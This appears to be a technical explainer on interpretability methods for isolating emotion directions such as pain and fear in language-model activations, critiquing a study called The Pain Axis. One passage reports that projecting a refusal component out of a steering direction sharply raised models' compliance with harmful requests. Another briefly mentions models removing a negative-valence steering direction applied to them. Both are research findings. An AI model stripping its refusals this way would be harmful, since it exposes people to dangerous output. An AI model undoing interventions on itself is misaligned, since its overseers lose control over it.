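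and its cosine with the pain-specific axis is 2 / 2.69 = 0.74.

**Against fear texts alone**, the direction is (3, 2, 0) − (3, 0, 2) = (0, 2, −2), with length $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. Its cosine with $f$ is

$$\frac{0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 0 - 2 \cdot 2}{2.83 \cdot 3.61} = \frac{-4}{10.2} = -0.39$$

and its cosine with the pain-specific axis is 2 / 2.83 = 0.71.

The pain and fear texts are the same in all three cases, but the two concepts look closely related, mildly related or partly opposed depending on the baseline. Something similar happens in real models. In *The Pain Axis*, the average cosine between pain and fear is 0.12 with the pooled baseline for pain and 0.58 when both directions use a neutral baseline. A cosine between two emotion directions therefore means little without information about the baseline.

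Subtracting fear alone removes all the negativity, but the result is slightly further from the pain-specific axis than the pooled direction is (0.71 against 0.74). This is because the subtraction removes what pain and fear share but also subtracts the part of fear that pain never had, which leaves −2 on the fear axis.

The table shows how this affects the scores of individual texts. It adds two kinds of text to the example: plain bad news, which is negative without pain or fear, and text about someone who is both hurt and frightened.

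| Text | Position | Score, neutral baseline | Score, pooled baseline | Score, fear baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | (3, 2, 0) | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Pain and fear | (3, 2, 2) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Bad news | (3, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Fear | (3, 0, 2) | 2.5 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Neutral | (0, 0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the fear baseline, a text about someone who is hurt and frightened gets the same score as a neutral text about a train entering a station, because the fear lowers the score as much as the pain raises it. A purely frightening text scores below the neutral one. So a low score on such a direction can mean that the text is neutral, that it contains a lot of the subtracted concept, or that it contains both concepts. The neutral baseline avoids this problem, but with it, a text about bad news scores more than two thirds as high as one about pain.

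### What a pool leaves in

A pool is a compromise between these two problems, and its composition determines where the compromise falls. If a share $p$ of the pool consists of fear texts and the rest is neutral, the pain direction in the example becomes

$$(3(1-p),\; 2,\; -2p)$$

As $p$ rises, the negativity in the direction shrinks and the negative weight on fear grows. The direction's cosine with $f$ falls from 0.69 to −0.39, crossing zero at $p = 9/13$, or about 69% fear texts. Its cosine with the pain-specific axis is highest at the same point, where it reaches 0.77.

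Subtracting bad news instead gives (3, 2, 0) − (3, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 0), which lies exactly on the pain-specific axis. The ideal control has the shared property and no distinctive features of its own. Real texts rarely meet this ideal, since even dull bad news has a topic, but controls with few distinctive features are preferable to vivid ones because they come closer.

The same arithmetic applies to a pool of five controls. If three are as negative as pain and two are not negative at all, roughly as in the pain study's core set, two fifths of the negativity stays in the pain direction. If fear is one of the three, its specific part has a weight of −2/5 = −0.4, much smaller in magnitude than the −2 from subtracting fear alone. A larger pool therefore spreads smaller negative weights over more concepts, but each control that lacks the shared property leaves more of that property in the direction.

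Dropping the neutral sentences from this pool would reduce the remaining negativity to a quarter, but it would also remove the only control that directly represents ordinary text. In the table above, the gap between pain and neutral texts falls from 3.6 to 1.4 when the baseline excludes neutral texts. That gap matters more than a little leftover negativity for a detector that will mostly be used on ordinary text.

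In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg write that their pain directions are "orthogonalized against those controls by construction", or made perpendicular to them, because the pooled average contains fear and negative-emotion sentences. Subtracting a pooled average lowers the cosine, but in the example it produces a right angle at only one particular mixture. The study later projects out the main components of variation among the controls, which removes more of the overlap.

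The negative weights may also explain why the words that the study's main pain direction suppresses most include "fear" and "concern" as well as "calm" and "relaxed". Tagliabue, Dung and Berg suggest that calm and concern both face outward, towards the world and its dangers, while psychological pain faces inward. A simpler explanation is that the baseline contains both fearful sentences, about footsteps in the dark, and calm ones, about weighted blankets, so both kinds of vocabulary would end up at the negative end however the model represents vigilance. The example with a half-and-half pool shows the same combination of a positive cosine with fear minus neutral, which comes from the shared negativity, and a negative weight on what is specific to fear. Rebuilding the direction without the fear sentences and checking the suppressed words again would help decide between the two explanations.

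### Geometry that comes from centring

Subtracting the average of all emotions, often called centring, has a further effect, which follows from the arithmetic whatever the model is like. The centred vectors sum to zero. Suppose there are $k$ of them, all of length $L$. Then

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = kL^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j$$

The last sum has $k(k-1)$ terms, so the average dot product is $-L^2/(k-1)$ and the average cosine between two different emotions is

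$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With two emotions, the average cosine between the centred vectors is −1. Subtracting the average of "afraid" and "terrified" from each would therefore make them exact opposites. The average cosine is −0.2 for six emotions, −0.14 for eight and −0.006 for 171. Real vectors differ in length, which can shift the average cosine, but the average dot product is always negative.

Cosines from small sets therefore need a different reference value from cosines in large ones. Among six centred emotions of equal length, a pair with a cosine of 0 is more similar than the average pair. Centring also leaves one fewer independent direction than there are emotions, because each vector is minus the sum of the others. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* accounts for this by comparing its eight emotion directions with random sets that have seven dimensions.

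In the Claude study, with 171 emotions, this forced average is too small to explain the clearly negative cosines between emotions such as joy and sadness. But centring still affects their sign. Suppose the average over a long list of emotions is (10, 0), where 10 is the offset that all texts share, and that happy texts average (10, 1) and sad texts (10, −1). Before centring, the cosine between happy and sad is 99/101, or 0.98. After centring, the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is −1. Centring removes the shared offset, which made the first cosine high, and leaves only the differences from the average, which point in opposite directions.

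### Unbalanced lists of emotions

After centring, zero is the average of the listed emotions, which is not necessarily neutral. Wang and colleagues treat the mean of their six emotions as a "neutral baseline", but four of the six (anger, sadness, fear and disgust) are unpleasant and only happiness is clearly pleasant. If the unpleasant emotions have a valence of −1, happiness +1 and surprise 0, the average is −3/6 = −0.5. Relative to that baseline, the unpleasant emotions are at −0.5, happiness is at +1.5, and a neutral text (valence 0) is at +0.5, on the same side as happiness.

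Wang and colleagues support their assumption that the baseline is neutral with their steering results, in which the model expressed the intended emotion in 91% of cases on their test set. But steering could work even if the baseline were unpleasant. Subtracting an unpleasant baseline would only add some pleasantness to the happiness vector, which would hardly stop it from making text happier. The shift matters more when a researcher uses the sign of a score to decide whether a text is pleasant or unpleasant.

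Hollowell looked for such an imbalance in the list of 171 words. In Gemma, 93 of the emotions fell on the negative half of the valence axis, while the positive ones were fewer but reached further out, as in the illustration, where the unpleasant majority sits close to zero and happiness far from it. To find out whether the imbalance came from the model or the list, he compared each emotion's position with human valence ratings, available for 161 of the words. Based on the ratings alone, 101 of these should have fallen on the negative side, and 88 did. He concludes that the imbalance comes from the word list.

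The imbalance may also affect the vectors' lengths. Hollowell found that more pleasant emotions tended to have longer vectors (r = 0.41), and that the shortest belonged to "troubled", "upset", "distressed" and "bitter". He interprets length as reflecting scale in the model's representation. But if the average lies nearer to the unpleasant emotions, subtracting it would also shorten their vectors, so part of the correlation could come from the choice of words. Recomputing the lengths with equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant words would show how much.

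Near-synonyms also unbalance a list. In Gemma, "afraid" has a cosine of 0.987 with "scared" and 0.983 with "frightened", so a list with all three includes almost the same direction three times. When Hollowell sorted the vectors into ten groups, the one for fear and overwhelm had 29 members, or 17% of the list. If each had a fear-specific part of 2, as in the worked example, they would add 0.34 to the average on the fear axis. Subtracting that average would leave every emotion unrelated to fear, such as "proud" or "bored", at −0.34 on that axis. A single fear word in the list would have added about 0.01 to the average. Averaging within each group first, and then across groups, would give fear the same weight as any other group. The researcher would then have to decide which emotions belong in each group, and in Gemma about a third of the assignments changed when Hollowell reran the grouping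 from a different random start.

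## Projecting out related directions, and other ways to separate concepts

How much of fear a pooled average removes from the pain direction depends on how many fear texts are in the pool. Projecting out removes a definite amount, namely the part of the pain direction that lies along the fear direction. If $v$ is the pain direction and $u$ is the fear direction scaled to length 1, the new direction is

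$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

Here $v \cdot u$ is the projection of $v$ onto $u$, and the remainder is perpendicular to fear.

### How projection differs from subtracting averages

In the worked example, pain is (3, 2, 0) and fear is (3, 0, 2), on axes for shared negativity, pain alone and fear alone. Projecting out fear gives

$$v' = (3,2,0) - \tfrac{9}{13}(3,0,2) = (0.92,\; 2,\; -1.38)$$

which has a cosine of 0 with fear by construction and 0.77 with the pain-specific axis, and keeps 52% of the original squared length.

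Subtracting averages also removes a multiple of the related emotion's vector. In the example, a baseline of only fear texts subtracts the whole fear vector, and a half-and-half pool subtracts half of it. Projection subtracts 9/13 of it, the only multiple that leaves the result at a right angle to the fear vector. A pool with about 69% fear texts would give the same direction, but the researcher would have to find that mixture by trial and error, and would need a different one for anger.

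Because the projected pain direction is at a right angle to the fear direction, the average fear text gets the same score as the average neutral text. The average pain text scores 2.6. Plain bad news still scores 1.1 because the direction keeps some negativity. A text that is both painful and frightening scores only 1.5 because the direction has a negative weight on what is specific to fear. Projection reduces both problems of the simpler baselines but removes neither. The cosine of 0 is not evidence that the model itself separates pain from fear, since the formula produces it for any two vectors.

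### Removing several emotions

Suppose the researcher also wants to remove the direction for bad news, (3, 0, 0). Removing bad news first gives (0, 2, 0), which is already perpendicular to fear, so removing fear afterwards changes nothing. Removing fear first gives (0.92, 2, −1.38), and then removing bad news gives (0, 2, −1.38), whose cosine with fear is −0.32 instead of 0. The second projection partly undoes the first because fear and bad news are not perpendicular.

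The solution is to remove everything the related directions span in a single step. A standard procedure, such as Gram–Schmidt or QR decomposition, converts them into perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, \dots, q_m$ that span the same space. The formula is then

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{m} (q_i \cdot v)\,q_i$$

The result is perpendicular to every related direction, and the order of those directions no longer matters. In the example, it is (0, 2, 0), which lies along the pain-specific axis.

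The Qwen3-14B experiment with opposed system prompts used this method for joy, love, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear and anger. For each emotion, the experimenters stacked the other six vectors into a matrix, computed its QR decomposition and subtracted the emotion's projection onto their span. They used the original vectors each time, so the order of the emotions didn't matter. Applying Gram–Schmidt to the seven vectors in sequence would have left the first unchanged and removed the most from the last.

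Each cleaned vector is perpendicular to the original vectors of the other six emotions, but not to their cleaned vectors. With only two emotions, the cosine changes sign. If anger and disgust start with a cosine of 0.8 and each loses its component along the other, the cleaned vectors have a cosine of −0.8. A token that raises the anger score will tend to lower the disgust score, even in a passage that expresses both. With seven emotions that all start with cosines of 0.8, the cleaned vectors have cosines of only −0.16. However, each keeps 23% of its squared length, compared with 36% after removing one other emotion.

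The experimenters coloured each token by the emotion with the highest score. Poetry had the largest share of tokens marked as love and many more marked as sad, which is plausible. But harmful requests from a jailbreak benchmark raised both fear and joy, and the experimenters had no held-out set of labelled texts to check the colours against. Their choice of layer is also questionable. For each emotion, they used the layer where the cleaned vector was longest. Activations usually grow longer in later layers, so this rule tends to select late layers whether or not they separate the emotions well.

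### Removing principal components

The methods so far remove directions that the researcher has named. Researchers can also remove whatever varies most in a set of comparison texts, without naming it. They run principal component analysis on the activations of those texts, keep the leading components $u_1, \dots, u_k$ until together they explain 50% of the variance, and project them out:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i \cdot v)\,u_i}{\big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(u_i \cdot v)\,u_i\big\|}$$

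The division scales the result to length 1. Principal components are always perpendicular, so the order of removal doesn't matter. Removing them is meant to keep out large differences between comparison texts, such as topic or sentence form, which can get into a contrast by accident, especially when the sets are small.

What the step removes depends on which texts the components come from. Sofroniew and colleagues use emotionally neutral transcripts, which differ little in emotion, so their main components should contain little of it. They report that their qualitative findings also hold without the step. *The Pain Axis* uses its control data, which include sentences about fear, anger and bad events as well as sentences about sunlight and trains. Some of the largest differences among those sentences are likely to be in pleasantness, so the step may remove more negativity after subtracting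 the pooled average has already removed some.

In an invented example, fear, anger and bad news each have a negativity of 3, while bodily sensations and neutral texts have none. Fear, anger and bodily sensations also have a specific part of size 2, each on a separate axis. Subtracting the average of these five controls from pain leaves 1.2 of pain's 3 units of negativity. The first principal component of the five averages explains 66% of their variance and consists mostly of negativity, so the 50% rule removes only that component. Removing it lowers pain's remaining negativity from 1.2 to 0.3 and the cosine between pain and fear from 0.32 to −0.05.

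Real sentences also vary within each category, so the leading components in the pain study may represent something else, such as topic. The researchers do not discuss whether their two steps remove the same thing. Projecting the finished fear and negative-emotion directions onto the removed components would show whether they do. It would also help explain why the cosine between pain and fear is so much higher with a neutral baseline (0.58 against 0.12). The researchers also took the principal components from the neutral sentences for the higher figure, so the change of baseline may account for only part of the gap.

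Removing something twice has different effects with subtraction and with projection. Subtracting the fear vector from pain twice gives (−3, 2, −4), which points away from negativity altogether. Projecting fear out twice gives the same result as doing it once, because nothing remains along fear after the first time. Projecting it out after subtracting some of it also gives the same result as projecting alone:

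$$(v - cf) - \big((v - cf)\cdot u\big)u = v - (v \cdot u)u$$

for any multiple $c$, because $f$ lies entirely along $u$. So if the removed components contained the whole fear direction, the share of fear sentences in the pool would have no effect on the final pain direction.

A small experiment with Gemma 3 1B may be a case of double subtraction. The experimenter subtracted the average of 12 emotion vectors from each one, then projected out a direction for neutral text. In early runs, the steered model produced garbled text in other languages. The experimenter dropped the projection, explaining that it subtracted the shared component a second time and pushed activations below zero. Subtracting a fixed vector twice could do that, but a true projection can only bring a component to zero. The failure may therefore have had a different cause, such as an error in the code or a poor neutral direction.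 The neutral direction came from a single sentence, so it probably contained much that was specific to that sentence.

### Erasing a label with LEACE

Projecting out cleans a direction. Concept erasure changes the activations instead, so that classifiers can no longer find a concept in them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive the smallest change that hides a concept from every linear classifier. For an activation $x$ and a label $Z$, such as whether the text is about fear, their formula is

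$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

where $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the average activation. $W$ is a whitening step, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations are correlated with the label, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. The formula then subtracts the result from $x$.

The formula is easier to compare with ordinary projection when the label has only two values. Let $\delta$ be the average activation on fear texts minus the average on all the others, $\mu$ the overall average, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary around $\mu$. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula becomes

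$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Ordinary projection of the centred activations uses the same expression without $\Sigma^{-1}$. Both LEACE and ordinary projection move each activation along $\delta$, but they measure the amount of fear in it differently. LEACE gives less weight to dimensions in which texts vary widely for other reasons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction, in whitened coordinates, for a label with two values.

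The guarantee follows from a theorem in the LEACE paper. For a broad family of standard loss functions, the theorem shows that linear classifiers can achieve no lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Ordinary projection along $\delta$ also makes the averages equal, and Belrose and colleagues show that an earlier method of this kind meets the same guarantee, but LEACE changes the activations less, as measured by mean squared distance. In a test on parts of speech in BERT, an older language model, an iterative method that removes one classifier's directions after another took out 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE needed to remove 17.

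The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one may still detect fear from, for example, how widely the activations scatter. It also doesn't imply an AUC of 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that scores can rank texts correctly even if the group averages are equal. Suppose 90% of fear texts score +1, the remaining 10% score −9, and every non-fear text scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a random fear text scores above a random non-fear text 90% of the time, so the AUC is 0.9.

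LEACE's smaller change may also preserve more of what two emotions share. Suppose that in the worked example texts vary three times as widely in negativity as on the other axes. Negativity is then a poor sign of fear, so LEACE relies mainly on the part specific to fear. When fitted on fear and neutral texts, it subtracts only one fifth of the fear vector from pain, which gives (2.4, 2, −0.4) and leaves most of pain's unpleasantness. Fear and neutral texts now have the same average, as guaranteed, but bad news scores 60% as high as pain, compared with 41% after ordinary projection.

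#### Correlated labels

Erasing fear also removes some pain whenever the two labels are correlated. For example, if 80% of fear texts are also about pain, compared with 20% of other texts, fear texts contain more pain on average, and $\delta$ therefore includes part of the pain direction.

No formula can avoid this loss. A perfect pain score would be 1 for every pain text and 0 for every other text, so it would average 0.8 on fear texts and 0.2 on the rest. The score could then be used to predict the fear label, which the guarantee rules out. If half the texts are about fear, the two labels have a correlation of 0.6, and no linear score on the erased activations can have a correlation above $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$ with the pain label.

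An experiment in the LEACE paper shows a mild version of this. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations on short biographies and then predicted each person's profession, which is correlated with gender. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they trained a new profession classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap also rose, to 0.158. Although gender was no longer linearly detectable across all the biographies, the new classifier's accuracy still differed between women and men in the same profession.

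For emotions, the corresponding problem would be an eraser that hides fear across all texts but still leaves frightened people in pain easy to distinguish from calm people in pain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes the overall guarantee from a stricter condition that applies separately within each group of the task label, here the pain texts and the other texts. It also discusses SPLINCE, a method that erases one label while preserving the covariance between the activations and another label. Here, SPLINCE would hide fear and leave the average difference between pain texts and other texts unchanged. That may help a classifier that uses the erased activations, but a researcher who computed a new difference in means from them would get the original pain direction back, including its overlap with fear.

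A simpler remedy is to balance the texts so that pain is equally common in fear texts and in the others. The labels are then uncorrelated, and $\delta$ contains no pain on average. The pain study's core set isn't balanced, because none of its 20 fear sentences counts as a pain sentence, while 100 of the other 180 do. The difference between the fear sentences and all the others would therefore include minus five ninths of the average pain sentence. Fitting the eraser on only the fear and neutral sentences would avoid this, but would leave just 40 sentences.

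*The Pain Axis* mentions LEACE only in an appendix, where Tagliabue, Dung and Berg tested whether removing pain itself changed the models' behaviour. They stacked the pain vectors from a band of layers, found the main directions among them, and made the model's weights perpendicular to all of these. They call this "in the style of LEACE", but they describe no whitening step, and they did not use the method to separate pain from fear.

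### Classifiers for pairs of emotions

Properties that fear and anger share don't help distinguish them, so a classifier trained to tell the two apart need not use them. For the 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B, Choi and Weber trained 190 such logistic regression classifiers, one for each pair. They averaged activations over the tokens of each comment, reduced the larger class to the size of the smaller one, and held out 20% of the texts for testing. Unlike a difference in means, the direction given by a classifier's weights adjusts for how much the activations vary across texts.

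A classifier trained to separate two emotions gives a direction specific to that pair. If the activations for pain and fear texts scatter equally in all directions, the pain-versus-fear classifier in the worked example has the direction (0, 2, −2), the same as subtracting the mean activation of fear texts from that of pain texts. It places neutral texts, which contain neither emotion, exactly on the boundary between the two classes. Recognising fear among 20 emotions requires combining 19 such classifiers, for instance by counting how many choose fear, and the combined rule has no single direction to add to the residual stream.

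Small classes are another problem. The rarest emotion in the Gemma data had 101 usable comments, so a balanced pair that includes it has about 160 comments for training and 40 for testing. With thousands of dimensions and 160 comments, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training set perfectly, and the direction it finds may depend on accidental details of those comments. Choi and Weber limit this with a penalty on large weights. An accuracy of 90% on 40 test comments has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

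Classifiers are therefore best for measuring whether two emotions are separable. Using their directions for steering is riskier, as Zou and colleagues found with logistic regression. Choi and Weber do report that directions from their classifiers can change how pleasant generated text is, but pleasantness is not specific to any one emotion.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for separate concepts without a contrast set. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a long list of feature vectors, using only a few at a time:

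$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the vector for feature $i$, $b$ is a constant, and most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero. Researchers label each feature by the texts that activate it. If one feature responded to fear and another to anger, the SAE would already have separated them.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg first tried to track pain with existing labelled features in Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 2B. They made 15 comparisons, such as all pain against all controls, or physical pain against harmless bodily sensations. They took the 50 features with the largest differences in each comparison and kept those that appeared in at least three comparisons. None of the 110 remaining features reliably tracked pain. Most captured the expression of emotion, general unpleasantness, or situations involving escape, injury and recovery. Of seven features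 labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one was active, in one or two comparisons. None responded when they put "I am a human in pain" before the pain sentences.

All three models completed all 20 physical-pain sentences with "Pain", so they did have the information. The study offers three possible explanations: pain is spread over features with other labels, the SAEs don't separate it cleanly, or the models have no distinct representation of pain. The later difference-in-means results are evidence against the third explanation but can't distinguish between the other two. Requiring a feature to appear in three comparisons may also have excluded features specific to one kind of pain. A weighted combination of several features might track pain even if no single feature does.

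The Gemma 3 1B experiment's conclusion was much more optimistic. The experimenter trained a new SAE with 2,304 features on 24 stories, two for each of 12 emotions, and compared the emotions using only features that were active for a single emotion. This choice guaranteed the result that all cosines between different emotions were exactly zero, because vectors with no active features in common always have a cosine of zero. The cosines were between 0.95 and 0.99 when all features were included. With only two stories per emotion, a feature that is active only for fear may represent a character or a setting rather than fear.

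### Splitting a direction into its parts

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, train an SAE on the differences between activations from target and contrast texts instead of on ordinary activations. For each token in the target texts, they find the most similar activation in a batch of contrast texts and subtract it from the token's activation. The SAE is very small, with 16 features and about four active at a time. It has no constant term and its feature strengths can't be negative, so it approximates each difference as a sum of positive amounts of a few vectors.

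To find out what each vector represents, the researchers steered a model with it and asked another language model to describe the change. They tested two contrasts, medical questions against general instructions and unsafe answers against safe ones, at two depths each in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The medical direction split into parts such as cell signalling, diseases, treatments and research studies.

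To measure purity, the researchers compared descriptions of what a vector added to answers on 128 instructions. In seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, the descriptions were more similar on average for the separate vectors than for the difference in means. Selection accounts for some of this, because the researchers kept only vectors that other language models judged relevant, distinct and consistent in their effect. Randomly chosen differences also improved when the researchers applied the same selection to them, though usually by less.

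Their most informative test combines the method with ordinary projection. The direction for unsafe answers contained vectors for calling a request illegal or refusing to answer. In Qwen at the middle layer, steering with the whole direction gave a score of 0.057 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of how fully a model complies with harmful requests. Projecting out a refusal vector raised the score to 0.352. The increase was smaller at Llama's middle layer, from 0.014 to 0.084, and slight or absent at the later layers of both models. So a difference in means can contain a part that works against its intended effect, and removing that part sometimes changes behaviour considerably.

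Singular value decomposition, a simpler method closely related to principal component analysis, can find some of the same structure. When Hiramatsu and colleagues used it in place of the SAE, the resulting vectors had a higher average purity in five of the eight combinations, although some averages are based on a single vector. But fewer of the vectors described harmful content, and projecting out the refusal vector found this way in Qwen raised the score only to 0.107.

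Hiramatsu and colleagues did not test emotions, but their method suits a question that the pain study leaves open. It might split the pain direction into parts such as shame, grief and injury, and a researcher could then remove shame and see what changed. The main obstacle is that the pain study has only 100 pain sentences, while Hiramatsu and colleagues sampled 8,192 prompts with answers from each dataset. In their method, language models also name, score and select the vectors with no human labels as a check, and the vectors depend partly on the random starting point.

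### Choosing a method

| What the researcher wants | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| To remove one known related emotion | Project out its direction | Other shared properties remain |
| To remove several known emotions | Project out everything they span | Little of the target may be left |
| To remove accidental variation in topic or style | Project out components of neutral texts | The components may contain nothing relevant |
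| To hide an emotion from all linear classifiers | LEACE on balanced texts | Correlated labels take part of the target with them |
| To measure whether two emotions are separable | A classifier for that pair | The direction may not suit other texts or steering |
| To find out what a direction contains | An SAE on the differences | It needs many texts and reliable labels |

With a few hundred sentences, ordinary projection is the safest first choice because it needs only the averages. LEACE also needs the covariance matrix, which has millions of entries when activations have thousands of dimensions. Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens to fit it in their experiments on large language models. If LEACE is fitted on only 200 sentences, it can equalise their averages and still leave fear detectable in new sentences.

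Neutral texts are a better source of principal components than emotional controls when the aim is to remove noise, because their components are less likely to take out a related emotion without the researcher noticing. To remove fear or general unpleasantness, a researcher can project out a direction built for that purpose, then compare the pain direction before and after each step to see which step changed it.

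## When subtraction removes real signal or leaves some behind

Subtracting related emotions can remove part of the target emotion, leave part of a related emotion in the direction, or give that related emotion a negative weight. The pain study has likely examples of all three. It also had to narrow its claim that pain is distinct from other negative emotions after rebuilding its directions with different baselines.

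### How the specificity claim changed

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg's original argument in *The Pain Axis* was that if pain were just a variant of negative feeling, its direction would cluster with those for fear, negative emotion and negative world state. Averaged over the paper's 25 models, those three directions have cosines between 0.59 and 0.73 with one another. The S2 pain direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with fear, 0.21 with negative emotion and 0.03 with negative world state.

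They checked this result in two ways. First, they rescaled every dimension of the activations by how much it varies across neutral sentences, which changed the cosines by an average of 0.02. Second, they removed the main components of all the controls from both the pain directions and the comparison directions. Originally, they had removed only the neutral sentences' components from the comparison directions. This change lowered the cosine between negative emotion and negative world state from 0.73 to 0.40. The pain directions still looked separate. For example, the cosine between S1 pain and negative emotion rose only from 0.06 to 0.13.

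The second check could hardly have come out differently. Let $v$ be the pain direction, $f$ the fear direction before any components are removed, and $P$ the projection onto the components of the controls. The pain direction is already perpendicular to those components, so

$$v \cdot (f - Pf) = v \cdot f$$

Removing them from fear therefore does not change fear's dot product with pain. It only shortens the fear vector, which moves the cosine further from zero. The dot product could change slightly because the original fear direction also lacked the components of the neutral sentences, but the check could not restore anything removed from pain.

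Both checks kept the original baselines, which differed between pain and the comparison directions. Version 2 of the paper (24 September 2026) added two constructions that use the same baseline for every direction. Barenholtz later applied both to static word embeddings. The second and third columns give the cosines of S2 pain with fear and with negative emotion.

| Baseline | Fear | Negative emotion | S1 pain with S2 pain |
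|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own recipe | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Neutral sentences for every direction | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| The same pool of controls for every direction | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The two alternatives cover 23 of the 25 models, which is probably why the S1–S2 cosine is nearly the same here (0.60) as for the full set (0.61).

The values in the first row are low by construction, because only the pain directions had fear and negative emotion subtracted from them. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg now acknowledge this and write that the pain representation shares a component with fear and negative emotion. They still claim that pain has a distinct component "after shared variance is removed", which is a narrower claim than near-perpendicularity and is compatible with all three rows. Even at a cosine of 0.77, pain can have a large component that negative emotion lacks.

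Neither alternative gives the true overlap. A shared neutral baseline can make unrelated concepts look similar, because the same vector is subtracted from both. Suppose the averages for pain, fear and neutral texts were three perpendicular vectors of equal length. The cosine between pain and fear would be 0, but subtracting neutral from both would raise it to 0.5. Interpreting the value of 0.58 therefore requires a reference, such as the cosine between pain and harmless bodily sensations with the same baseline. The higher value for negative emotion is harder to explain by the shared baseline.

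A shared pool has the opposite problem. If it consists of the five control categories, with averages $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_5$ and overall average $\bar{\mu}$, then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} (\mu_{pain} - \bar{\mu}) \cdot (\mu_j - \bar{\mu}) = 0$$

because the deviations from an average sum to zero. Before the directions are scaled to length 1, pain's dot products with the five control directions must therefore average zero in any model, and removing the same components from every direction does not change this. A value of 0.14 means that pain is slightly closer to negative emotion than to the average control, which says little about how much the two have in common.

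The last column shows a cost of subtraction. S1 and S2 describe the same kinds of pain in different wording, so their directions should be similar, and with a neutral baseline they nearly coincide. But part of that agreement comes from unpleasantness, which both sets contain. If S1 pain also has a cosine of 0.77 with negative emotion, removing negative emotion from both directions would lower their cosine to

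$$\frac{0.92 - 0.77^2}{1 - 0.77^2} = 0.80$$

This equals the value for the shared pool, though the match may be a coincidence. The further drop to 0.60 probably comes from the controls. In the study's own method, each version subtracts its own control sentences and removes their components, so differences in wording between the two sets of controls end up in the pain directions. The part specific to pain is therefore harder to reproduce than pain as a whole.

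### Whether unpleasantness is part of pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg define pain as a state that is "typically aversive and disliked by its subject". They also assume that pain is distinct from general negative valence. The two statements are compatible because a feature can be essential to a concept and still be shared by similar concepts. For example, lemons and limes are both sour, so subtracting limes from lemons would leave yellowness and little sourness. The result would help someone tell the two fruits apart but would describe a lemon poorly.

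The published cosines give a rough idea of how much is at stake. With the neutral baseline, 0.77² or 59% of the pain direction's squared length lies along negative emotion, and 0.58² or 34% lies along fear. These shares overlap, because fear and negative emotion have a cosine of 0.68 with each other. The share that lies in the plane of the two directions is

$$\frac{0.58^2 + 0.77^2 - 2(0.58)(0.77)(0.68)}{1 - 0.68^2} = 0.60$$

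After projecting out negative emotion, also projecting out fear removes almost nothing more. Most of what pain shares with fear it also shares with anger and disgust, and this common part is most likely unpleasantness. The calculation uses averages over models, and the shared neutral baseline may inflate all three cosines, so the true share could be well below 60%.

One view is that only the remaining 40% counts as a representation of pain. A model that represented painful events simply as very bad events would also have a direction that separates pain from neutral text, so finding such a direction doesn't show that the model represents pain in particular. But the remainder depends on which controls are subtracted. Adding shame to the controls would change the remainder, and probably shrink it, even though the model was the same. It would also be odd to call the remainder pain if it contained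 no unpleasantness.

On the opposing view, the whole vector represents pain, because the whole activation is available to the model when it reads about pain, including the part shared with fear. Using the whole vector avoids removing part of the concept, but any effect it has might come from negative feeling in general.

Philosophical theories of pain differ on whether badness is part of pain. The overview in *The Pain Axis* includes the view that pain is a perceptual state representing a disturbance in the body, and the view that pain represents the disturbance as bad for the subject. Subtracting badness removes part of what makes a state pain on the second view, but not on the first. Calculations on activations can't settle which view is right, so researchers have to decide whether to subtract badness based on the question they are studying.

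The vector left after subtraction suits questions such as whether a model represents pain separately from fear, or whether a change in behaviour comes from pain rather than from bad feeling in general. It also suits a detector that has to ignore angry or frightening text. The original vector is better for asking whether a state plays the role that pain plays in people and animals, because avoidance and attempts at relief are central to that role.

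Subtraction may explain one of the study's main negative results. Models steered with the pain direction did not try to end the steering, while Tagliabue, Dung and Berg cite another study in which models did remove a direction for negative valence. They suggest that their pain direction may correspond to passive coping, as when an animal stops trying to escape. The subtraction may instead have removed the part of pain that motivates escape. Repeating the test with a pain direction built against neutral sentences would help decide between the two explanations.

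Subtraction may have removed bodily content in a similar way, because the bodily-sensation control roughly cancels the bodily vocabulary of the pain sentences. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg conclude that physical pain is the least central kind of pain for language models, perhaps because it matters less in the training data or because a system without a body has little use for it. Ferrara's results look similar. At higher strengths, steering Llama-3.1-8B with the pain direction made nearly every completion mention guilt, shame or failure, but none contained a word for physical pain.

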